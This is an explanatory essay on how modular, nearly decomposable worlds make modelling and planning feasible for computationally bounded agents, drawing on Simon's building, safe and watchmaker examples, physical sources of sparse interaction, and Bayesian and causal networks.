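# How a modular world makes modelling and planning feasible for agents with limited computation

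## What a modular world is, and why an agent with limited computation needs one

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a delivery robot or a person planning a holiday. A modular world is one made of parts that affect each other much less, or much less directly, than the pieces within each part affect one another. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the best-known statement of the idea, with examples from chemistry, economics and business firms. In a modular world, an agent can deal with one part at a time. This takes far less memory and computing time than dealing with everything together, which is usually infeasible.

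### Too many states to list

Suppose there are thirty rooms, each either warm or cold. A state of this small world specifies which rooms are warm, so there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the same figure in *Agent Design Space*. A laptop can just about hold a list of a billion items. An agent that is unsure which rooms are warm needs a probability for every state, or about a billion numbers. To predict the next state from the present one, an agent needs a table with an entry for every pair of states, or about 10¹⁸ entries. Each extra room doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of entries in the table.

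Thirty variables is also very few. The same textbook gives the example of a program that must recognise a letter in a 30-by-30 grid of black or white pixels, which has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible states, a number 271 digits long. A thermostat can work from an explicit list of states, since its two settings and three conditions of the air make only six combinations. The textbook's section on *Features and States* rules out such lists for practical problems.

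A bounded agent has little memory and computing time compared with the number of states its world can be in. Its world model (whatever it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do) therefore cannot be a list of states. Variables give a shorter description. For example, a house with thirty rooms, each either warm or cold, has about a billion possible states but needs only thirty variables. However, if each room's next temperature depended on all thirty present temperatures, the rule for a single room would still have about a billion cases. Rules can be much smaller than this because most things depend directly on only a few others. Whether a lamp is on may depend on the bulb, the switch and the electricity supply. If each of these has two possible conditions, the rule for the lamp has eight cases, however many other lamps the house has.

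### Modules, links and interfaces

An interaction graph has a node for each variable and a link between any two variables that affect each other directly. A switch in the hall affects the electricity bill only through the lamp and the meter, so the graph has no link between the switch and the bill. A module is a group of variables that affect each other more, or more directly, than they affect variables outside the group. The variables through which two modules affect each other make up their interface. For a trip abroad, booking the flight and getting to the airport are nearly separate problems, because their interface consists only of the choice of airport and the time.

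The textbook's section on *Modularity* applies the word to the agent's own design and defines it as the extent to which a system breaks up into interacting modules that people can understand separately. The world's modularity is a different property. An agent's software can be modular even if its surroundings are not, and modular software does not make those surroundings easier to predict.

Three conditions tend to go by the one name of modularity, and they have different consequences.

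- **No interaction.** Two buildings stand apart, each with perfect insulation, and nothing that happens to the temperature in one makes any difference in the other. An agent can treat each building alone, for as long as it likes, with no error.
- **Sparse interaction.** Each variable has few direct links, however strong those links are. The lamp is an example: it depends on three things, and cutting the power puts it out completely.
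- **Weak interaction.** Links between modules exist, possibly a great many of them, but each has a small effect. In a moderately dense gas every molecule pulls faintly on many others, while much stronger forces hold each molecule together.

Sparseness shortens the description of the world, because the rule for each variable mentions few others. It does much less for an agent that has to keep track of a changing world it cannot fully see. Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, explain why: unless a system falls into completely separate processes, any two of its variables will at some time in the past have felt a common influence, so they are correlated. An exact record of the agent's uncertainty must then cover all the variables jointly, and it grows exponentially with their number even when the rules of change are short. Weakness is what helps here,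 since many of those correlations are too faint to be worth storing. (Boyen and Koller use "sparse interaction" for something else again, processes that interact weakly most of the time and strongly on occasion, like cars on a freeway when one of them brakes hard. That is sparseness in time, and has nothing to do with the number of links.)

An agent that accepts a small error can ignore weak interactions, which makes its description of the world sparse. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. The error depends on how far ahead the agent wants to predict, and Simon had a theorem about this dependence.

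### The row of rooms

Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the links within its subsystems are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and poorly insulated partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is close to one temperature.

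Write r_ij for the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. It is large if they share a partition, small if they share a room wall, and zero if they do not touch. With the cubicles listed room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every coefficient outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Simon's own illustration has eight cubicles in three rooms, A, B and C:

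| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **C1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |
| **C2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
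| **C3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | – |

Here ε is 2. Rooms A and C share no wall, so heat gets from A to C only through B. The interactions between the rooms are therefore sparse as well as weak.

Simon stated two propositions about such systems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. A short calculation with his coefficients makes both concrete. Suppose all cubicles have the same heat capacity, so that cubicle i changes temperature at the rate Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i). Differences inside a room then die away at a rate of at least 100, which means that they shrink to about a third of their size in every hundredth of a unit of time. For the average temperatures a, b and c of the three rooms, the sums come out as

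- da/dt = 2(b − a)
- db/dt = 3(a − b) + 3(c − b)
- dc/dt = 2(b − c)

and differences between these averages die away at rates of 2 and 8, far more slowly.

Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 24 and 18 degrees in room A, 20 and 16 in room B, and 18, 12 and 6 in room C. The room averages are 24, 18 and 12. After 0.05 units of time, every cubicle is within a tenth of a degree of its room's average, and the averages have hardly changed, at 23.4, 18 and 12.6. After 2 units, the averages are 18.1, 18 and 17.9. If a unit is two days, these times are about two and a half hours and four days, which matches Simon's story.

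An agent predicting temperatures in room A over the first hour or so can assume that the room's walls insulate perfectly. To predict the following days, it needs only one thermometer per room, which means three instead of eight. Its prediction for room C depends on the average temperature of room B, not on which corner of B was warm. In a building of 100 rooms with 50 cubicles each, using one average per room reduces 5,000 numbers to 100. Simon argued that analysing a complex system without this kind of structure could require more memory and computation than people have.

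### How near is "nearly"?

The three equations for the averages are exact in this building because every cubicle in a room happens to have the same total coupling to the room next door. In most systems they would be approximations, and the general result is a limit theorem for systems whose coefficients outside the blocks approach zero. Ando and Simon (1961) showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems together with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem.

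*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for Markov chains, processes that jump at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. For any acceptable error, there is a time T and a level of coupling between blocks below which two approximations stay within that error. Up to time T, one can compute each block as if the others did not exist. After T, one can track just the total probability of each block, and recover the detail by dividing that total among the block's states in fixed proportions.

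The theorem covers linear systems, including Markov chains, and some nonlinear systems, as long as they stay near an equilibrium where a linear approximation is good. How strongly the blocks can be coupled also depends on their internal properties, because each block has to settle internally before much leaks out of it. If a thick wall with coefficient 1 replaced the partition between A1 and A2, every coefficient outside the blocks would still be at most 2, so the matrix would look as nearly decomposable as before. But A1 would exchange heat more readily with B1 next door than with the rest of its own room, and a single thermometer would no longer describe room A. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) therefore derives the accuracy of the approximation from both the internal properties of the blocks and the maximum coupling between them.

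No fixed threshold separates nearly decomposable systems from others. In *Stochastic Data Clustering*, Meyer and Wessell (2010) measure coupling by the share of the matrix's total that lies outside the blocks (for Simon's building, 12 parts in 512, or 2.3 per cent). They state that this figure is meaningful only when compared with the figures for other ways of dividing the system, or for other systems.

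Yu and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that the original theorem needs a single period of time that suits every block, after the slowest block has settled but before the leakiest has leaked. A building with a broom cupboard and an aircraft hangar may have no such period, and they see little reason to expect one in large, heterogeneous networks. They instead judge each group of states separately, by how long a random walker stays inside the group and how evenly it spreads there. This also suits an agent with limited computation better, because such an agent can't inspect the whole matrix.

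### The safe with ten dials

The building example is a problem of prediction. For an agent that has to act, Simon used the example of a safe, in the same essay as his better-known parable of two watchmakers. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations. Someone trying them blindly will on average test half, or 5 × 10¹⁹, before the door opens. A machine that tested a billion combinations a second would need about 1,600 years to test that many.

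Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks faintly when it reaches its correct setting. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, then moves on to the next. Each dial takes about 50 trials, so the whole lock takes about 500. At one trial a second, opening it takes under ten minutes.

The dials are equally independent in both safes, because turning the third never moves the seventh. Independence alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the safes. In the safe without clicks, the only test is whether the door opens, and that depends on all ten dials together, so nine correct settings and one wrong one produce the same result as ten wrong ones. The click adds a test for each dial that depends on that dial alone. Simon cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for this kind of search, "selection by components".

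The number of trials depends on how finely the feedback divides the problem. If a click sounded only when both dials of a neighbouring pair were right, each of the five pairs would take about 5,000 trials, or 25,000 in all. With one click for each half of the lock, the total would be about 10¹⁰. The dials don't need separate signals. A display showing how many dials are correct would work as well as the clicks, because a thief who turns one dial at a time knows that any change in the count came from that dial. The thief can't use this method if the display stays blank until every dial is right.

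Separable feedback is also useless without separable dynamics. If turning the fourth dial moved the third, the thief would still hear a click when each dial was right, but setting the fourth could undo the third. An agent that plans one part at a time therefore needs to be able to change each part without disturbing the others, and to tell whether a part is right before the rest are. Simon attributed all selectivity in search to information from the environment, either feedback during the current attempt or experience from earlier ones. A good enough world model can replace the click, since a thief with drawings of the lock could check each dial on paper.

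The row of rooms shows both requirements. Suppose each of the three rooms has a heater with 100 settings, only one of which is right. If the agent's only signal is a lamp that lights when all three rooms are comfortable, it will have to try half of the million possible combinations on average. With a thermometer in each room, it needs about 150 trials, plus some readjustment because a little of the heat from room A goes through the wall into B.

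## Why interactions tend to be sparse, and where they are not

Modular worlds are rare among conceivable ones. If a coin toss decided whether each pair of thirty variables affected each other directly, the chance that the variables would fall into two groups of fifteen with no link between the groups would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all thinkable ones, but he held that they are common in nature. If so, something must make them more likely. Two possible reasons are the way complex things come into being and the form of physical laws.

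### Two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. That makes 111 small jobs of ten steps each. A finished subassembly holds together, so when Hora answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current job.

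Suppose there is a chance p = 0.01 that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora for each watch. The true ratio is about half that. Write E_n for the average number of steps it takes to put n parts together, including the wasted steps. The watchmaker must first get to n − 1 parts and then take one more step, and with probability p that step ends in a phone call and he starts again from nothing. So E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 + pE_n, which gives

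E_n = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the formula gives about 2.3 million steps per watch. Each of Hora's jobs takes 10.57 steps on average, so a watch takes him 1,174. Tempus therefore needs a little under 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

Simon's slip was to charge Hora five parts for every attempt. Five is about right for an interrupted attempt, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those cost ten. On Simon's figures Hora would finish a watch in about 614 steps, fewer than the number of parts in it. (He kept the 4,000 in his later book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a passage that Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes.) The slip does no harm to the argument, because the ratio depends far more on how often the phone rings:

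| Chance of a call per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

With p at 0.01, every 69 extra parts double the time Tempus needs to finish a watch, while Hora's time grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Even dividing the watch into just two stable halves of 500 parts each would let Tempus finish about 77 times faster.

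Simon meant this as a model of how complex things form without a designer. Parts drift into a small volume at a steady rate, and a cluster that has not reached a stable state has a constant chance of dispersing before the next part arrives. In this model, hierarchies are common because other complex forms rarely have time to form. He thought the model understated the advantage of hierarchies, since in reality a large unstable cluster is probably more likely to disperse than a small one.

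The argument assumes that stable intermediate forms exist. If ten-part clusters fell apart as easily as larger ones, Hora would be no better off than Tempus. In chemistry, atoms and molecules are such forms. Simon suggested, half seriously, that large states play the same role in politics. He noted that Alexander's empire broke up after his death into some of the major units that had composed it, and that Alexander had found conquest harder on frontiers without large, stable states.

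Parts that are stable on their own before assembly may not be independent afterwards. A watch subassembly can hold together on the bench and still depend on the rest of the finished watch, where a single spring drives everything. Molecules tend to stay modular, because the strong internal bonds that hold a molecule together also make it a module. The parts of living things are less likely to stay independent, because they keep changing after they have joined. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, quotes Richard Levins on systems whose components have evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". A history of assembly from stable pieces is therefore decent evidence of hierarchy but weaker evidence of near-decomposability.

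### What physics contributes

Physicists can describe a system of many variables by its Hamiltonian, a formula that gives the energy of every state. They can write it as a sum of terms, some with a single variable and others with a product of two or more. For 30 variables with two possible values each, such as the warm or cold rooms in the previous section, the complete sum has 2³⁰ coefficients, about a billion.

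The laws of physics contain very few of these terms. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) points out that each term in a physical Hamiltonian typically multiplies between two and four variables. The maximum is four in the standard model of particle physics, and the usual equations for electromagnetism and fluids also stay within this range. The paper gives two main reasons. Near a resting state, the first few terms of a series expansion are a good approximation. For an observer who sees only large-scale quantities, the higher-order terms tend to become negligible. With at most four variables per term, the thirty rooms need 31,931 coefficients instead of a billion.

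The interaction graph can still be dense. If every room affected every other in pairs, no term would contain more than two variables, but the graph would have all 435 possible links. Sparseness comes from locality, the principle that things directly affect only what is next to them. For thirty rooms in a row, locality leaves one constant, 30 terms for single rooms and 29 for neighbouring pairs, or 60 coefficients. The number of coefficients now grows only in proportion to the number of variables, as Lin and colleagues stress. If the rooms are also all alike, three different coefficients are enough.

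Locality explains why a room affects the room next door and not one three doors away, but not why some neighbours, such as cubicles in the same room, interact much more strongly than others. Simon's explanation for matter was that atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. An oxygen atom can form two. When two oxygen atoms join, each uses both of its bonds, leaving none for a third atom, so only weaker forces act between the molecules. A typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond between molecules. Strong bonds do not always run out so early, though. A chain of carbon atoms has a free bond at each end however long it gets, so it can grow indefinitely. Simon applied the same idea to people, who can hold only one conversation at a time and cannot be friends with thousands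 of others.

Electrical forces are much stronger than gravity, yet gravity governs the motion of planets. Positive and negative charges balance within small regions of matter, so large bodies exert little net electrical force on each other. Gravity has no opposite charge to cancel it, so it is an exception to the modularity of physical interactions.

A force that weakens with distance can still leave each particle strongly affected by distant matter. *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* (Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo, 2009) defines an interaction whose energy falls off with distance r as 1/r^α as short-range only if α is greater than the number of dimensions of space. In three dimensions, if matter is spread evenly, the amount at distance r from a particle grows as r². Gravitational energy falls off as 1/r, so a shell of matter at distance r contributes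 in proportion to r² × 1/r = r, and far shells contribute more than near ones. Doubling the radius of the whole system therefore quadruples the particle's gravitational energy. The energy of attraction between neutral molecules falls off as 1/r⁶, so a shell's contribution is proportional to 1/r⁴, and all the molecules beyond ten times the closest distance together contribute only a thousandth of the total.

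With long-range forces, the energy of the whole is not the sum of the energies of its parts, however large the parts are. Campa and colleagues illustrate this with a model magnet made of tiny magnets that each point up or down and act equally on all the others. If the left half points up and the right half down, each half has a large negative energy on its own, but the whole has an energy of zero. The interaction between the halves is as large as their two energies combined, so an agent can't treat it as a small correction.

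This magnet is still easy to describe, because its energy depends only on how many of its N tiny magnets point up, which is one number instead of N. An agent with limited computation can cope with a densely connected world if each part responds only to a total.

Short-range forces make a module independent of its surroundings only if the module is large compared with the reach of the forces. *Ensemble Inequivalence in Mean-field Models of Magnetism* notes that in small systems, such as atomic clusters, the energy at the surface is too large a share of the total to neglect. The surface holds 48.8 per cent of the atoms in a cube of 1,000, but only 0.6 per cent in a cube of a billion.

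### Links that cross the boundaries

Nerves and telephone wires carry strong, specific interactions over long distances. Simon remarked that where such channels exist, nearness is a poorer guide to what affects what. These channels can also destroy modularity while leaving the world sparse. If each house on a street of 1,000 affects only its next-door neighbours, cutting the street in the middle severs one link. If 500 telephone lines then join the houses in random pairs, no house has more than three links, but about 250 of the lines cross the midpoint. Choosing the two halves more cleverly would lower this number, but it would stay far above one. Real telephone calls are not random, and Simon expected a chart of who talks to whom to show dense clusters. An agent would have to find those clusters from the calls, because a map of the street wouldn't show them.

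Simon himself named consumption as an exception to sparse interaction in an economy. In his account, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on aggregates such as the average price level. Tables of the flows between industries show this nearly decomposable pattern. But households buy from almost every industry, so consumption interacts strongly with most of the economy. When wages fall, bakers, hairdressers and bus companies all lose business. An agent can handle one such hub by tracking household spending separately and, given that spending, treating the industries as modules, but this gets harder as the number of hubs grows.

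A hub causes more trouble when the agent can't see it. If one boiler heats thirty otherwise separate rooms, a model that includes the boiler needs only thirty links. When the boiler is left out, each room's temperature is a clue to every other's, so all 435 pairs of rooms appear connected. Lin and colleagues add this caveat to their own argument, noting that a simple Hamiltonian generally becomes complicated if an observer discards some of the variables or sees only mixtures of them.

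Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that simple low-order functions explain how neural networks recognise objects in camera images. In photographs of woodland, the variation in brightness follows the same statistical pattern at every scale, so there is no particular distance beyond which pixels stop being related. They also argue that telling cats from dogs requires correlations among many pixels at once, not just averages and pairwise correlations. This is a strong objection to the expectation that raw data will be sparse, but a much weaker one to the claim that physical laws are sparse, since each pixel mixes the effects of light, surfaces and camera. An agent may have to find better variables than pixels before it can use the world's modularity.

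### Weak links with large effects

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, agreed with Simon that complex systems need hierarchy. But in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, he called it "a little optimistic" to assume that the links that cut across the hierarchy matter less than those within it. He argued that these links are nonlinear, so there is no general way to predict their effects. He preferred to call complex systems "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time". In a 2001 paper, excerpted on the blog Integral Postmetaphysical Nonduality, he wrote that hierarchies interpenetrate, sometimes only slightly and sometimes so much that it is hard to say which parts are subordinate.

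The introduction gives no example, but suppose a heat sensor in room B shuts down the heating of the whole building at 60 degrees. On ordinary days the sensor has no effect on room C, so an agent that measured the link over a year without fires would estimate its strength as zero. During a fire, the sensor affects the temperature in every room. A single coefficient can't describe this link, so the link doesn't fit the matrix in the previous section.

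A nonlinear link between modules is harmless if its effect levels off at a small maximum and the module it affects tends to settle down after a disturbance. Many systems don't settle down. If small disturbances inside a module double every hour, making the link a thousand times weaker gives the agent only about ten more hours of accurate prediction. Cilliers's objection is therefore strongest for links with thresholds and for modules that amplify small disturbances, while Simon's confidence is better placed where disturbances die away, as heat differences do.

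### Do we only notice the modular parts?

Simon himself raised a further doubt, that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding because they are so hard to analyse. He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or see it as hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not. But he thought, because of the watchmaker argument, that the first was "at least half the truth".

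A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems are modular, and that scientists understand 18 of those but only 8 of the other 80. Textbooks would then describe 26 systems, of which 18, or 69 per cent, are modular. A reader who took textbooks as a fair sample would think modularity is more than three times as common as it is.

The size of the bias depends on how much easier modular systems are to understand, which here is a factor of nine. As this factor grows, understanding a system becomes stronger evidence that it is modular, but the textbooks become a less representative sample of the world.

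There is reason to think the ratio is not enormous. In *Bigger than Chaos*, Strevens (2003) sets out to explain how simple behaviour can coexist with tangled interactions and even result from them. A gas, for example, can obey a simple law because its molecules collide so often. The method he describes assigns probabilities to the behaviour of individual molecules or animals and combines them into a law for the whole system. In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, he gives statistical physics and population genetics as examples and calls the method the main tool science has for systems that are nowhere near decomposable. He also finds its success puzzling, because it relies on an assumption that seems false of just those systems. Still, its successes mean that we can't infer that a system is modular from the fact that we understand it.

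People can also notice a system without understanding it. Those who depend on the weather know that it exists, however badly they predict it. The selection effect should therefore distort the list of systems with good theories more than the list of systems people know about.

The physical arguments are less exposed to this doubt. Charges cancel and atoms run out of bonds even in matter that nobody has analysed. But these facts concern atoms and molecules, and an agent may care about rents or crime. The essay *Complex systems* argues that Simon's reasons for expecting modularity (design and evolution) are unlikely to hold for a city. Somebody designed the zoning board and the school administration, but truancy, crime and property values result from many separate processes that strongly affect each other. The essay offers this as a reasonable expectation, without measurements. For an economy,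 a table of flows between industries can provide measurements, because it records which industries trade with each other whether or not anyone has a theory of them.

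## Bayesian networks: describing a sparse world with few numbers

A Bayesian network records which uncertain variables depend directly on each other. Its graph has a node for each variable, and following the arrows between nodes never leads back to the starting node. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable also has a table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

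### The product formula

Anyone can write the joint probability of several variables as a product, taking them one at a time: P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. The bar means "given". This is always true and saves nothing. For thirty rooms, each warm or cold, the factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ numbers, which adds up to 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823. A Bayesian network drops from each factor every earlier variable that is not a parent:

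P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Suppose the thirty rooms stand in a row, and each depends only on the one before. The first room needs one number, its chance of being warm. Each of the other 29 needs two, its chance of being warm if the previous room is warm and its chance if the previous room is cold. So 1 + 2 × 29 = 59 numbers replace more than a billion, and they still give the exact probability of every state. If the first room is warm half the time and each later room matches the previous one with probability 0.9, the chance that all thirty are warm is 0.5 × 0.9²⁹, or about 2.4 per cent.

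A network of n two-valued variables, each with at most k parents, needs at most n × 2ᵏ numbers. For thirty variables with at most three parents each, that is 240. This limit grows in proportion to the number of variables, but each extra parent doubles the size of a variable's table. A parent with a weak influence adds as many rows as one with a strong influence.

### Reading independence off the graph

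Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once an agent knows the third, learning one of them tells it nothing more about the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a standard example, which he uses in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014). The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Either one can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With four seasons and two values for everything else, the five tables hold 17 numbers, against 63 for the full list. The graph contains three kinds of connection:

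- **Chain: rain → wet → slippery.** Rain is evidence that the pavement is slippery, but not to someone who already knows whether it is wet.
- **Fork: rain ← season → sprinkler.** A running sprinkler suggests a dry season and so less rain. To someone who knows the season, it suggests nothing about rain.
- **Collider: rain → wet ← sprinkler.** This connection carries no information until someone observes the wet pavement or one of its consequences, such as a person slipping.

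The d-separation rule combines these patterns. If Z is a set of variables the agent has observed, a path between two other variables is blocked when it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between the two variables, they are independent given Z. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent given the season, but not given both the season and a slippery pavement.

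*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) explains why no test based only on the graph could find more independences than this rule does. Those it finds hold whatever numbers are in the tables, so an agent can rely on them even if its probabilities are rough guesses. Any independence it misses fails for some choice of numbers. The paper also gives an algorithm that applies the rule in time proportional to the number of links, by searching outwards from the starting variables instead of checking every path, of which there can be an enormous number.

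An agent can use the same algorithm to find out which tables it needs before it does any arithmetic. To calculate the chance that room 3 is warm, with no observations, it needs only the tables for rooms 1, 2 and 3, which hold five of the 59 numbers. Errors in the tables for the other 27 rooms would not affect the answer.

A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. In a Bayesian network, the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents are always enough. For room 10, these are rooms 9 and 11. For rain, they are the season, the wet pavement and the sprinkler.

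A module's interface does the same for a whole group of variables. *Structured Representation of Complex Stochastic Systems* (Friedman, Koller and Pfeffer, 1998) builds large networks out of objects with inputs and outputs, and cites Simon on how common weakly interacting subsystems are. Given an object's inputs and outputs, its internal variables are independent of the objects outside it. For example, most of what happens inside a car on a highway doesn't affect other drivers, who respond only to a few things such as the car's lane and speed.

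### Explaining away

The sprinkler belongs to the blanket of rain because two causes of the same effect compete to explain it. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, illustrate this with Harry, who starts sneezing in the house of a new acquaintance. He may have a cold coming on, with probability 0.08, or an allergic reaction to a cat. The chance of a cat is 0.1 and a cat sets off his allergy with probability 0.8, so the chance of a reaction is also 0.08. Either cause makes him sneeze with probability 0.9, both together with probability 0.99, and nothing else does. There are three ways for him to be sneezing:

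- cold alone: 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.0662
- allergy alone: 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.0662
- both: 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.99 = 0.0063

The probability of a cold, given the sneeze, is (0.0662 + 0.0063) / 0.1388, or 0.52. If Harry then learns that he is having an allergic reaction, only the last two cases remain. The probability of a cold falls to 0.0063 / 0.0725, or 0.087, because the allergy explains away the sneeze. Before he sneezed, learning of an allergy would not have changed the probability of a cold.

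In the full example, Harry doesn't learn about the allergy directly. He notices small paw prints, which a cat or a dog might have left, and then hears a small dog barking. Working through the example's tables gives these probabilities of a cold:

| What Harry has noticed | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 |
| Sneezing | 0.52 |
| Sneezing and paw prints | 0.27 |
| Sneezing, paw prints and barking | 0.45 |

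(Henrion and Druzdzel's program gives 0.44 for the last of these, because it adds up rounded figures.) The barking explains the paw prints, which makes a cat less likely. An allergy is then less likely too, so a cold becomes a more likely cause of the sneeze. Most of the people who thought aloud about this problem for Henrion and Druzdzel got the direction of each change right.

This makes it harder for an agent to treat its world piece by piece. Harry's beliefs about the dog and the cold are independent until he observes the sneezing and the paw prints. After that, he can't update one without updating the other. Observations can therefore link an agent's beliefs about parts of the world that remain separate.

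Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, calls explaining away the most common pattern but notes that the reverse also occurs, where finding one cause makes another more likely. Henrion and Druzdzel give the exact condition for two otherwise independent causes, which compares two products. The first is the probability of the effect when both causes are present times its probability when neither is. The second is its probability when only one cause is present times its probability when only the other is. Once the effect is observed, the causes compete if the first product is smaller, support each other if it is larger, and stay independent if the two are equal. For the sneeze, the products are 0.99 × 0 = 0 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the causes compete. If fuel and a spark together produce smoke with probability 0.9, and the probability is 0.1 in every other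 case, the products are 0.09 and 0.01, so someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel should think a spark more likely.

### Tables as mechanisms

An arrow in a Bayesian network need not run from cause to effect, because a network with an arrow from smoke to fire can describe the same probabilities as one with an arrow from fire to smoke. But putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does not put out the fire. In *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2019), Pearl describes causal Bayesian networks, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another only if the second responds to the first. Each table then represents a mechanism that sets a variable's value from its parents' values and some random disturbance.

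This lets an agent predict the results of actions. If someone switches the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer affects whether it is on. The agent removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product, sets the sprinkler to "on" wherever it appears, and changes nothing else. Suppose half of all days fall in a dry season, when it rains on 10 per cent of days and the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent. In the wet season, these figures are 60 and 10 per cent. Rain then falls on 35 per cent of days overall. Seeing the sprinkler on lowers the chance of rain to about 16 per cent, because the season is probably dry. Switching it on leaves the chance at 35 per cent, so an agent that treated this action as an observation would wrongly expect it to make rain less likely.

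When something in the world changes, the agent also needs to change only a small part of the network. If somebody puts a tent over the pavement, the agent deletes the arrow from rain to wetness and changes one table out of five. Pearl notes that a network built against the causal order would need much more elaborate changes.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of weather stations in two countries. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in both, but the countries differ in how many stations are high up. Here is a two-valued version with invented numbers:

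| Probability of | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| High station | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cold, given a high station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cold, given a low station | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cold | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| High station, given cold | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| High station, given mild | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The top three rows completely describe each country using an arrow from altitude to temperature, and the bottom three do the same with the arrow reversed. An agent that moves from the first country to the second has to relearn one number if its arrow points from cause to effect, and three if it points the other way.

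A local change can leave most of a non-causal model intact. Suppose warm air flows along the row of thirty rooms from room 1 to room 30, and a builder insulates the last wall. The causal network needs one new table, and the reversed network needs only two, for rooms 30 and 29. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) therefore goes too far in claiming that, in general, a non-causal model needs retuning as a whole. Schölkopf and colleagues' wording, that "many, if not all" terms change, is safer.

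### Are the mechanisms really independent?

The product formula holds for a causal network if the disturbances are independent of each other. Whether the mechanisms themselves are independent is a separate question. Schölkopf and colleagues state the principle of independent causal mechanisms, that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Under this principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives an agent no information about another. More formally, the second condition means that compressing the descriptions of two mechanisms together takes no less space than compressing them separately. The variables can still depend heavily on each other, as altitude and temperature do, even when the distribution of altitudes gives an agent no information about how altitude affects temperature.

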